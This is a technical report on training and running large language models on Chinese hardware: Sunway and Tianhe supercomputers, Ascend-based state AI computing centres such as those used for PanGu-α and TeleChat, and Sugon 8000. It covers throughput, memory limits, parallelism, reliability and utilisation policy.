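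### Faster training routines for the SW26010-Pro

Attention was an obvious target for improvement on the Sunway chip. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which make different comparisons between tokens in parallel. For a sequence of S tokens, each head produces S² scores, one for each pair of tokens, or 268 million at 16,384 tokens. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 has 32 heads per layer, so the scores for one layer and one sequence of this length would take up 17 GB at 16 bits each, more than the 16 GB of memory in a Sunway core group.

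FlashAttention, a method designed for GPUs, never stores the full set of attention scores. It processes the sequence in blocks and, for each token, keeps the largest score so far (m), a running sum of exponentials, and a partial output. If a later block contains a larger score m′, the program multiplies the sum and the partial output by e^(m − m′). The result is the same as with standard attention, apart from rounding.

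*SWattention* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to the SW26010-Pro. It divides the work among the six core groups, then among the 64 computing cores in each, and loads data while the cores calculate. Attention ran about 2.0 times as fast as the standard version in FP32 and 2.5 times as fast in mixed precision, and sequences of 16,000 tokens fitted in memory. Overall, training GPT-style models was at most 1.26 times as fast as before. If the 2.5 and 1.26 figures come from the same test, attention had previously taken about a third of each training step.

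BaGuaLu ran one process on all six core groups of a chip, but most of the existing Sunway routines for matrix products were for a single group. Matrix products are also hard to split evenly among six groups. Cutting one into 2 × 2 blocks gives four pieces, which leaves two groups idle. A 4 × 4 division gives 16 pieces, which take three rounds and keep the groups 89% busy (16 of 18 slots), and an 8 × 8 division raises this to 97%. But smaller blocks reuse less data, so each one runs less efficiently.

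*SwFormer* (Wu, Zhu and Chen, 2025) measures in advance the speed of many ways to divide matrix products into blocks, and chooses the fastest for each product. It can also merge small blocks into larger ones, and it reorders the work so that pieces of one operation fill gaps left by another. Better division made training of GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as with earlier Sunway libraries, including SWattention. Reordering gave a further speedup of up to 1.32 times on GPT-style models.

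These are only speed tests, but the hardware could probably train a model to completion. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule the 13-billion-parameter version needs about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At BaGuaLu's best speed per node, 1,000 nodes would take about 22 days. Training Apertus on the 96,000 nodes would take about 66 days if a dense model ran as fast as BaGuaLu's smallest one. Both estimates leave out failures and restarts, but they suggest that lack of speed alone does not explain why no well-known model has come from the machine. Developers with access to better chips had little reason to take on the extra programming.

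Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu released GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model, in 2022. Its developers planned a version for Sunway, but it is unclear whether they finished it. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in 2026, the open-source project FlagOS quickly adapted it to four Chinese chips, from Moore Threads, T-Head, Metax and Hygon, but not to Sunway.

### A separate Sunway card for AI

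Sunway's designers have also developed an AI accelerator card that plugs into an ordinary server. *SW-IntraCC*, by Zhao, Gu and colleagues, describes a processor with four core groups of 32 computing cores each. Unlike the SW26010-Pro, it has HBM (about 15 GB per core group) and systolic arrays, which are grids of simple units that multiply matrices by passing numbers from neighbour to neighbour.

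Zhao and colleagues planned for training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 cards, with each matrix split across the four groups on a card. The groups must therefore exchange results constantly. The usual ring method takes three rounds, each needing about 25 microseconds to start and 15 to synchronise. In the new method, every group writes its data to shared memory, synchronises once, and reads what the others wrote. This was up to 2.15 times as fast. Overlapping the exchange with computation hid up to 59% of the remaining communication time.

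The team tested a single card and projected that, for a run on 2 trillion tokens, communication inside the cards would fall from 34.9 days to 21.6. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that communication takes over 20% of training time. If 34.9 days were a fifth of the run, the whole run would last 175 days, and each card would have to sustain about 435 TFLOP/s. The Nvidia GPUs in Alps sustained 304 TFLOP/s each. Either communication inside the cards takes much less than 20% of training time, or the projected times are too short.

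Later work on the card includes *SW-Inf* (2026), a method for running trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The Wuxi centre is also part of an effort to promote Sunway designs for AI. In *环球产业对话之863计划*, an article on the news site Huanqiu, Lin reports on a visit to the centre and to Tecorigin, a local AI chip company, and presents the Sunway architecture as suitable for AI as well as science.

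### Neural networks inside scientific simulations

The largest recent AI runs on the new Sunway machine have been scientific. One simulated the electrons in a molecule. Chemists describe electrons as occupying spin orbitals, each of which holds one electron or none. With 120 spin orbitals, the electrons have up to 2^120 (about 10^36) possible arrangements, far too many to list. A neural network can instead learn a function that gives the weight of any arrangement.

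The Tom's Hardware article *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* describes the training loop, in which the program samples arrangements from the network, calculates an energy for each, and adjusts the network to bring its predictions closer to the molecule's true energy. The program needs no training text or images because its training signal comes from the equations of quantum mechanics. The run used about 96,000 chips, roughly as many as BaGuaLu, with 92% strong-scaling efficiency and 98% weak-scaling efficiency.

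This project also required software development. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *swJulia*, built a Sunway compiler for Julia, a programming language popular with scientists, and used it to run a transformer-based quantum chemistry simulator. The simulator is probably the same program or a closely related one. Sunway can therefore run a transformer, but this one has a far more specialised task than a language model.

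Climate scientists have also used the machine. Duan, Zhang and colleagues ran the model described in *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* on 34 million cores, or about 87,000 chips. At a resolution of 1 km, each layer of the atmosphere has around 510 million cells. Neural networks in such models usually replace slow formulas for processes like cloud formation and radiation, while conventional code still calculates how the air moves.

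In *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both Sunway and Tianhe hardware to study how the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel ages. The conventional method picks atomic jumps at random according to their rates and wastes most of its steps on atoms that hop back and forth. The team estimated that simulating one year of ageing that way would take a leading supercomputer about 30 years. They used reinforcement learning to train a network to favour jumps that lead to lasting change. On a single A100, their method was 162 to 452 times as fast as the conventional one, and it scaled with 92–97% efficiency on four supercomputers.

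Han and colleagues' network learns on small blocks of material and then works unchanged on larger ones, so the big machines mainly run an already trained network. Each atom's next move depends only on its surroundings, which keeps most communication local. High efficiency on such a program helps materials science, but it is weak evidence of how well the same machine would handle All-Reduce for a large language model.

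### The MT-3000 and what it lacks for training

The latest Tianhe machines use the MT-3000, a processor that the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed for scientific computing. It has 16 general-purpose CPU cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, and reaches 11.6 TFLOP/s in FP64 at 1.2 GHz. The control and accelerator cores form four clusters, each with its own memory. Han and colleagues report that Tianhe-3, the exascale machine, has over 110,000 nodes and 1.6 EFLOP/s of FP64 performance. That is about 14.5 TFLOP/s per node, so its chips probably run faster than 1.2 GHz.

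The MT-3000 can do 16-bit arithmetic, but published figures for its speed need care. Lu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers*, list 32.4 TFLOP/s in FP16. They count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas Nvidia counts two. Their own timings confirm this. Multiplying an 8,192 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 one takes 2.75 × 10^11 FLOP by the usual count, and one cluster needed 24.17 milliseconds. That is 11.4 TFLOP/s, exactly twice the speed in the paper. By the usual count, the chip's peak is therefore 64.8 TFLOP/s:

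| Chip | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP per byte needed to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-3000 | 64.8 | 120 | 540 |
| SW26010-Pro | 55.3 | 307 | 180 |
| Nvidia A800 (PCIe version) | 312 | 1,935 | 161 |

The MT-3000's biggest weakness for training is its memory bandwidth. It has slightly higher arithmetic throughput than the Sunway chip but well under half the bandwidth. Like the Sunway chip, it relies on ordinary DRAM, which limits its bandwidth.

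Large matrix products can get around this. Suppose a cluster keeps an n × n block of the result on the chip and streams in the two input matrices. For each column of one and row of the other, it reads 2n numbers, or 4n bytes in FP16, and performs 2n² FLOP. That gives n/2 FLOP per byte, so n must be at least 1,080 to reach the required 540. A block of that size takes about 4.7 MB in FP32, which fits in the 18 MB of a cluster's 24 vector memories. Lu and colleagues reached 70% of peak on their largest product.

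Other parts of training have no such remedy. At 28 bytes per parameter, an Adam update of a billion parameters would take the MT-3000 at least 0.23 seconds. Memory capacity is also limited. Each cluster has about 20 GB of usable memory, enough for 1.25 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, not counting activations. A 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 56 clusters, or 14 chips.

The chip is also difficult to program. Each control core works with 16 accelerator cores, and instructions bundle several operations that the compiler or programmer has to schedule in advance. Programmers have to move data explicitly between three levels of memory, much as on Sunway. Unlike the parts of a GPU, the clusters do not share memory, so they exchange data by sending messages.

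### MTTorch and language-model inference on Tianhe

The main published attempt to make training practical on the MT-3000 is *MTTorch* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from Nankai University and NUDT. It implements the core operations in transformer training for the chip's vector units. PyTorch loads these as an add-on library, so researchers can keep using PyTorch without modifying it.

Two techniques account for much of the speedup. The first speeds up reductions, in which many cores combine their numbers into one, for example to add up the terms in a softmax. The second, ping-pong buffering, is the same double buffering that swDNN used on TaihuLight. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to 8 times on one cluster and nearly linear scaling across nodes. The speedups are relative to slower code on the same chip, so they don't show how the chip compares with a GPU. Nearly linear scaling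 is also easier to get when each node computes slowly, because communication then takes a smaller share of the time.

More detail is available on inference, the use of a finished model. Lu and colleagues at Beihang University built an inference system called THInfer with about 10,000 lines of C++ and assembly code. Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which involves large matrix products like those in training. In the second, decoding, it generates one token at a time and reads all its parameters for each step. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB in FP16, so one MT-3000 could produce at most about nine tokens per second for a single user. When it serves many users together, they share each read of the parameters.

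THInfer runs the two stages on different groups of clusters. A third group stores the intermediate data that decoding needs, and when this buffer is full, the system stops accepting prompts. THInfer also combines small operations with neighbouring matrix products to reduce main-memory accesses. In a test of a 30-billion-parameter model on 12 clusters, equivalent to three chips, the unoptimised program produced 0.07 tokens per second. Hand-written FP16 routines raised that to 2.47, combining operations to 3.02, batching and splitting the model to 27, and separating the stages to 34, almost 500 times the original speed.

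The team then compared ten MT-3000s with one A800, running Llama 2 models with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model size | One A800 (tokens per second) | Ten MT-3000s (tokens per second) | Speed of one A800 ÷ one MT-3000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 584 | 975 | 6.0 |
| 13 billion | 345 | 301 | 11.5 |
| 30 billion | 116 | 105 | 11.0 |
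| 70 billion | Out of memory | 64 | – |

Lu and colleagues chose ten MT-3000 chips to match the peak speed of one A800. By the usual count, however, ten MT-3000s have about twice the A800's peak speed, so the comparison favours Tianhe. The A800 could not run the largest model because the model's parameters take up 140 GB and the card has 80 GB of memory. The GPU also ran DeepSpeed, although according to the paper another program, vLLM, improves throughput by two to four times. Even doubling its throughput would have put the single A800 ahead on all three models that fitted in its memory.

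Programmers may still be able to get better performance from Tianhe machines. Qi, Fang and Zhang, of NUDT, developed DeferAttention, an attention routine for inference that postpones the sums in the softmax so that the chip can combine them over larger blocks. It reached up to 85% of the chip's theoretical peak. Training also requires the backward pass, the optimiser step and the exchange of gradients, so good inference results give only an optimistic bound on training speed.

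### Software for home-grown chips

In June 2026, Chinese researchers launched Yisuanfangzhou, a software platform meant to reduce the hand-written code that domestic chips require. China Daily's *China unveils software platform to boost use of homegrown supercomputing chips* (2026) reports that institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology of China and Sugon developed it together. It includes a library of 16 solvers, an AI agent that sets up engineering simulations, and a tool that translates programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

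The developers say the translation tool succeeds automatically in 71% of cases and cuts a typical 10-hour job to about 30 minutes. They plan to connect the platform to the Orient supercomputer and the National Supercomputing Internet, and later to support more kinds of chip. The announcement doesn't mention Sunway or Tianhe processors. The platform is mainly for moving scientific programs, although deep learning is among the fields its solvers cover.

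AI could in principle write the missing routines for Sunway. *CodegenBench* (2026) tests language models on 20 common Sunway routines, which it treats as unusually hard because so little public code and documentation exists for the processor's instructions. The centres have more of both, so they could give a model much better material than outside researchers can.

### How far secrecy limits the answer

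The new Sunway machine is poorly documented, even for a large supercomputer. Published node counts conflict, and its makers disclose little, as reflected in the Tom's Hardware headline *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor*. Most of what outsiders know comes from papers by scientists who used the machine. These papers describe record runs and would not reveal a model that a government department trained for its own use.

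Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the absence of widely used models trained on these machines. Developers of such models want customers and scientific credit, and a popular model trained entirely on Chinese supercomputer chips would be good publicity. It is therefore unlikely that a leading public model was trained on a Sunway or Tianhe machine without anyone saying so. It is quite possible that a smaller model for a ministry, a military laboratory or a local company was.

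The national centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou, which run Tianhe machines, have operated several generations of hardware, including machines with Intel and Nvidia chips. A language model from either centre would therefore count as evidence for the MT-3000 only if the developers said which processors they used for training, and for how much of it.

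## State AI computing centres and the models trained in them

Chinese developers have completed far larger training runs in AI computing centres than anyone has reported on a Sunway or Tianhe machine. The centres described here use Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which have HBM and fast 16-bit arithmetic but negligible FP64 performance.

### From supercomputing to AI computing

The State Information Center (2020), a government research body, defined an AI computing centre as public infrastructure that supplies the computing power, data and algorithms AI applications need. Its planning guide, *智能计算中心规划建设指南* (2020), lists uses such as speech interfaces, self-driving cars and smart manufacturing. The Beijing city government's glossary, *名词解释*, gives a more technical definition, describing server clusters based on chips such as GPUs.

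National policy continued to support the scientific centres alongside the new ones. In their 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other agencies called for general computing, AI computing and supercomputing to grow together. China's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOP/s in FP16 at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to MIIT figures in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, a Xinhua report by Zhou and Tang (2026). That implies about 790 EFLOP/s in June 2025.

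The new total equals the peak speed of about 2.2 million H100s. This national figure includes private companies' clusters as well as state centres. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, put capacity above 2,450 EFLOP/s one month later, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Growth of 12% in a month is possible but faster than the recent average, so the two agencies may count differently.

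The target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOP/s, about four and a half times the June figure. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, and that the new five-year plan includes some clusters of 100,000 or more. The plan also provides for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment from 2026 to 2030, but this covers all kinds of information infrastructure.

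### Who pays, who operates and who gets access

Local governments have led the construction of many AI computing centres, either directly or through companies they own. State telecoms companies are the other big public investors. China Mobile alone has contracted more than 7 GW of AI data centres, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

The central government may soon take a larger role. The NDRC is drafting a five-year plan worth about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) for a national network of AI data centres, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state telecoms companies could operate most of the sites, which planners want to link by 2028.

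Access depends on the customer's size. A large internet company can lease whole buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the biggest tenant leases a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. Smaller customers rent accelerators over the internet and pay for what they use, an arrangement described in *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. China Daily mentions "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks", which are meant to make it easier for small firms to buy computing time.

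### Cloud Brain II and PanGu-α

Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, opened Cloud Brain II in 2020. It has 4,096 Ascend 910 processors. Each reaches 256 TFLOP/s in FP16 and draws up to 310 watts, according to *PanGu-π* (2023), a paper on a later Huawei model. Together they have a peak of about 1.05 EFLOP/s and draw up to about 1.3 megawatts. Their peak is a fifth of the 16-bit peak of the 96,000 Sunway nodes that BaGuaLu used, with less than a twentieth as many chips.

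The best-known model trained on the machine is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and their partners. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe three versions in *PanGu-α*. The largest is a dense model with 207 billion parameters in 64 layers. The team began training it on 2,048 Ascend chips and later switched to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. The jobs ran through ModelArts, a Huawei cloud platform that reserves processors and manages jobs.

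Fitting the model into memory took most of the ingenuity. An Ascend 910 has 32 GB, while the parameters alone fill about 750 GB in FP32. Zeng and colleagues matched each way of dividing the work to the speed of the links it would use:

- Inside a server, where links are fastest, they split the matrices of each layer across eight chips.
- Between the servers in a rack, they used pipeline parallelism, with 16 stages of four layers each.
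- Between racks, where links are slowest, they used data parallelism, with 16 copies of the model.

One copy of the model therefore occupied 16 × 8 = 128 chips, and 16 copies filled all 2,048. Each chip held about 1.6 billion parameters. Adam with ordinary mixed precision needs 16 bytes per parameter, which would take 26 GB and leave little memory for anything else. The team shared the optimiser's work among the 16 copies, much as ParO did in BaGuaLu. Dividing the FP32 master copy and the running averages 16 ways would reduce the requirement to under 8 GB.

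The team also discarded many of the activations and recalculated them as needed during the backward pass, a technique called rematerialisation. This requires extra arithmetic, but arithmetic capacity is an Ascend chip's most plentiful resource.

The team filtered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text down to 1.1 terabytes of training data. The number of tokens the largest model processed is uncertain. Its step counts and batch sizes imply about 409 billion, while the paper's table of data sources implies about 320 billion. Even the higher figure is only two tokens per parameter, compared with more than 200 for Apertus. By the 6ND rule, training on 409 billion tokens would require 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about seven weeks at 30% utilisation.

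The loss was still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues call their models under-trained. On held-out web text, the largest version had a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty in predicting the next token) of 15.6, compared with 17.7 for the 13-billion-parameter version, a modest gain for 16 times as many parameters. The team ran its main set of Chinese language tests only on the two smaller versions. PanGu-α was nonetheless trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, a year before BaGuaLu's 500-step run.

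Baidu and the laboratory also trained the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan, partly on the machine's Ascend chips and partly on Nvidia GPUs. A team led by Tsinghua University trained CodeGeeX, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing programs, on 1,536 of the machine's processors. The run took two months, according to *CodeGeeX* (2023).

Training CodeGeeX on about 850 billion tokens took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Over two months, that averages only about 3% of the chips' peak speed. Immature software is probably part of the reason, because the team was still optimising MindSpore, Huawei's training framework, during the run. For example, they merged small operations so that the chips accessed memory less often. In 2023 the laboratory announced another 200-billion-parameter language model, Peng Cheng Mind.

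### Wuhan's city centre

Wuhan opened one of the first city-level centres in May 2021, also with Ascend chips. It started with 100 PFLOP/s in FP16, equivalent to about 390 Ascend 910s, and later doubled in size. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation used it to develop Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and sound. Wuhan University used it for LuoJia, a framework for analysing satellite images.

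A centre of this size is useful for training small models and adapting existing ones. At 200 PFLOP/s and 30% utilisation, it could train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about eight days, but it would need more than three years to train Apertus.

CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It recommends a cluster of around 10,000 high-end accelerators, running at EFLOP/s scale, for pretraining a large foundation model. It considers centres with hundreds of PFLOP/s sufficient for inference or for training models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer. By that standard, even a dozen centres like Wuhan's would not amount to one site for training a leading model.

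### China Telecom's Shanghai cluster

State-owned China Telecom trained an early version of its TeleChat language model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved training to its cloud division's centre in Shanghai. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips, with eight in each server.

These chips are newer than those in Cloud Brain II. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training another model on Ascend hardware, gives 64 GB of HBM per card with a bandwidth of 1,800 GB/s, slightly less than the A800's 1,935 GB/s. It describes both as weaknesses for very large models. It also reports slow 64 GB/s links between cards, but China Telecom's servers use HCCS, Huawei's faster link between chips.

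The largest TeleChat2 model is dense, with 115 billion parameters. It was trained on 10 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, slightly more than for Apertus. Utilisation was between 33.8% and 36.3%, a little above the 31% on Alps but well below the 55.2% that ByteDance achieved with Nvidia GPUs.

Keeping utilisation steady on more chips required a change to the pipeline. In pipeline parallelism, a batch passes through the stages in small pieces called micro-batches. Later stages have nothing to do until the first piece reaches them, and there is a similar wait at the end of the step. With p stages and m micro-batches, the share of time that chips spend idle is roughly:

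(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

On 512 chips, each copy of the model had eight stages and processed 16 sequences per step. If each sequence is one micro-batch, the chips are idle for 7 ÷ 23, or 30%, of the time. On 4,096 chips, the team limited the batch to 4 million tokens so that the model would still learn well, and each copy had only eight sequences per step. The idle share would have risen to 7 ÷ 15, or 47%.

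The solution was to give each chip two separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. Work then reaches the last stage sooner and the wait is about half as long, which brings the idle share back to 30%. The idle shares in this table are estimates from the formula:

| Chips | Tokens per sequence | Stages | Sequences per copy | Layer groups per chip | Estimated idle share | Measured utilisation |
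|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8,000 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 30% | 36.3% |
| 4,096 | 8,000 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 30% | 33.8% |
| 6,144 | 8,000 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 23% | 34.1% |
| 4,096 | 128,000 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 27% | 34.5% |

Hardware faults caused most of the interruptions. The team recorded 184 failures, including 36 in the optical modules that connect servers and 33 in high-bandwidth memory. Only eight were in the AI cores or the Ascend processors as a whole. After the team improved its inspections and recovery software, the longest uninterrupted training session lasted 12 days, and core hardware ran for an average of four days between failures. At that rate, 184 failures would take two years, so either the cluster was much less reliable at first or many faults didn't stop training. Engineers also struggled with unclear error codes and had trouble finding which server had caused a fault.

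The trained model was competitive with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a good Chinese open model from the previous year, but not clearly better. Before fine-tuning, the 115-billion-parameter version scored 81.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 77.2 for the smaller Qwen model. It scored lower on the harder MMLU-Pro, 53.2 against 63.8, and on several programming tests, but higher in mathematics.

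### TeleChat3-MoE

China Telecom then moved to mixture-of-experts models. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three, all trained on Ascend chips. The last column is calculated from the experts' dimensions.

| Total parameters | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts per token, including one shared | Expert parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 billion | 45 | 192 | 5 | 2.7 billion |
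| 438 billion | 54 | 256 | 9 | 15 billion |
| 1,119 billion | 61 | 384 | 9 | 26 billion |

The largest model was trained on 8,192 chips. It has nearly ten times as many parameters as the dense TeleChat2 model but uses much less computation per token. It has 61 layers, compared with three in BaGuaLu's largest model.

Liu and colleagues, who work at China Telecom and Huawei, describe utilisation as high but give no percentage. They also give no failure counts, so the TeleChat2 figures remain the better evidence on reliability. However, they report how much speed the cluster gained from fixing particular problems, which indicates how much it had been losing.

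The biggest problem was a power-saving feature. An Ascend chip lowers its clock speed when its operations are consistently very short, because this usually means there is little work to do. MoE training involves many short operations as tokens travel to and from the experts, so the chips slowed down during training. A firmware change raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips.

Monitoring software and other background processes were also competing with training for the servers' ordinary processors. Reserving some cores for training sped it up by another 10–15% on large clusters, and a change to memory management added 3–5%. If these gains multiply, the three fixes together made training about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast without better chips.

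The team also reduced All-to-All traffic. The experts are spread over 16 chips in two servers, and a token is often routed to several experts in the other server, so a plain All-to-All may send it across the slower network between servers several times. In the new method, the servers exchange their tokens once, then each server discards the tokens its experts won't process and distributes the rest over its fast internal links. Throughput rose by about 15%. BaGuaLu's MoDa method likewise kept the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

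Moving a model to different hardware can also introduce errors that don't crash the program but could spoil weeks of training if they aren't fixed. Before one large run, the loss on two hardware platforms diverged even though the first forward pass gave matching results. The team compared intermediate values and traced the problem to weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly during training. The two software frameworks applied it differently.

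Engineers used to need about seven days to find a good way to divide a model over thousands of chips. A new planning tool did it in half a day. With its plan, a training step for the 438-billion-parameter model took 39.97 seconds on 4,096 chips, compared with 40.08 seconds for the best manual plan. China Telecom has released the TeleChat3 models openly. The training report focuses on infrastructure, so it is stronger evidence that Ascend clusters can handle models of this size than that the models are good.

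### How much capacity sits idle

Official figures can make the centres look busier than they are. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) gives a nationwide "utilization rate" of 71.4% for computing facilities in June 2026. In Zhou and Tang's Chinese report, the term for this figure is 上架率, which the Beijing glossary defines as the share of racks that are in use. The figure also covers all computing facilities, not just those for AI.

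A rack full of accelerators counts as used even if nobody is running a program on them. If 71.4% of a centre's racks were in use and their chips ran training jobs half the time at 34% utilisation (the figure for TeleChat2), the centre would deliver about 12% of the speed it could provide with every rack full.

CAICT acknowledges that the load on AI computing centres varies widely, and says that those led by local governments or state-owned investment companies in particular need to deliver more value. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) writes that advanced capacity is scarce while older and weaker hardware is underused. She attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor matching of supply with demand, and inadequate scheduling.

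Competition between local governments contributes to the problem. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which towns and counties have won projects from major cities, amid concerns about overbuilding. A local government may want its own centre for reasons such as investment and prestige, even when a larger shared one would be more useful for training.

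Everlyn and colleagues dispute the popular idea that China's data centres are mostly empty. They tracked more than 1,000 facilities, with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, and found that published estimates of the national total differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the underlying data. Their count is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about vacancy, but it is compatible with Liang's account, because large commercial sites can be full while small public ones struggle to find users.

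Connecting the small centres can't fully solve the problem. If two centres each trained a copy of the 115-billion-parameter TeleChat2 model, they would have to send each other 230 GB of 16-bit gradients at every step. That takes nearly five seconds on a dedicated link of 400 gigabits per second, the speed that the new five-year plan promotes for major routes. Processing a batch of 4 million tokens takes only about seven seconds on 4,096 chips running at 100 TFLOP/s each. Fine-tuning and inference are much easier to spread across centres, because each job can run entirely at one site.

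### The government's response

Shanghai tightened its requirements for new centres in January 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智算中心建设导则（2025 年版）* (2025) requires applicants to conduct a feasibility study, choose a scale and purpose that suit the intended users, and accept city oversight throughout the centre's life.

National policy has concentrated on making existing capacity easier to find and share. An official action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to connect the public computing resources of leading providers by 2026 and to achieve basic nationwide interconnection by 2028. Under a companion scheme, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, regional and industry nodes register computing resources, give each a standard identifier, and handle trading and scheduling. The government had approved 17 regional nodes by September 2026, according to China Daily. The National Supercomputing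 Internet, which serves Sugon 8000 among other machines, has a similar purpose.

The government is also collecting better data. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, said in July 2026 that a live database covered 70% of the country's computing resources and could show each centre's operating status (ITHome, *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%*, 2026). If officials published how busy the chips were, outsiders would no longer have to rely on rack occupancy.

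In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that new data-centre projects with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to Free Malaysia Today's version of the report, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case (China Economic Review, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*). The NDRC's draft plan for a national network is somewhat looser, calling for at least 80% domestic technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

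Under the reported guidance, a new state-funded centre could not install Nvidia's H200 even if Washington approved the sale. Private companies that build without state money would not face this ban. The policy gives Huawei and its Chinese competitors a protected market, although limits on chip manufacturing restrict their supply. Under the policy, customers must also adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA before running them at a new state-funded centre. Incompatible software is already one reason capacity sits idle, so the policy could make the new centres harder to fill, at least in the short term.

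## Sugon 8000 and the National Supercomputing Internet

Sugon 8000, which Sugon built in Zhengzhou, handles both simulation and training, unlike the Ascend clusters. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen Xi, 2026) covered the launch on 10 July 2026 for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Sugon presented the machine as China's first cluster of 100,000 accelerator cards built entirely from domestic technology. It is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, an online platform that gives users access to computers at many sites. Most published figures for the machine and the platform come from Sugon or state media.

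### How the machine is built

The site began trial operation early in 2026 with just over 30,000 cards, according to Yang Xue's *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁* (2026). Sugon had expanded it to 60,000 by April, and China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) described the cluster as the country's largest dedicated to "AI for science", the use of AI models on scientific problems.

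The building block is scaleX, a system Sugon exhibited in December 2025. *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* (Li Wenyao, 2025) reports that one cabinet holds 640 cards and 16 cabinets form a block of 10,240. Sugon gives the block's peak speed as more than 5 EFLOP/s, or about 490 TFLOP/s per card, but does not state the precision.

The launch announcement credits chips from Hygon and other Chinese designers but gives no model numbers. Hygon, which has been on the Entity List since 2019 along with Sugon, sells x86 server processors and a line of accelerators called deep computing units (DCUs). DCUs work much like GPUs and handle FP64 as well as lower-precision formats. Their programming tools resemble those for GPUs, so moving existing AI software to DCUs should take less work than moving it to Sunway.

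The network, scaleFabric, carries 400 gigabits per second and uses remote direct memory access, which lets one computer read or write another's memory without involving that computer's processor. Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, told China Securities Journal that the end-to-end delay is as low as 0.9 microseconds and that a single network can connect more than 110,000 cards (Yang Jie, 2026, *探访国家超算互联网核心节点：国产算力驶入十万卡时代*).

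The computers sit in a fluorinated liquid that boils at about 50°C. People's Daily reports that the hardware runs at 80–90°C, so the liquid around it boils and carries the heat away as vapour. A condenser turns the vapour back into liquid, which returns to the tank. Sugon says cooling and other overheads add 4% to the electricity the computers use.

### One chip for simulation and AI

Sugon calls its approach 超智融合, the merging of supercomputing and AI computing. Sugon 8000 uses the same chip for both, so a centre can serve both groups of users without installing separate machines, one with FP64 processors and one with AI chips. The chip supports formats from FP64 down to 8-bit integers (INT8), and INT8 is mainly useful for running finished models.

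Other Chinese designers have adopted the term. A 2026 notice from a Guangdong supercomputing society (广东省高性能计算学会), *重磅登顶全球 TOP500！学会副理事长卢宇彤教授领衔“灵晟”超算刷新世界算力纪录*, applies it to LineShine, which puts its AI units inside its main processors.

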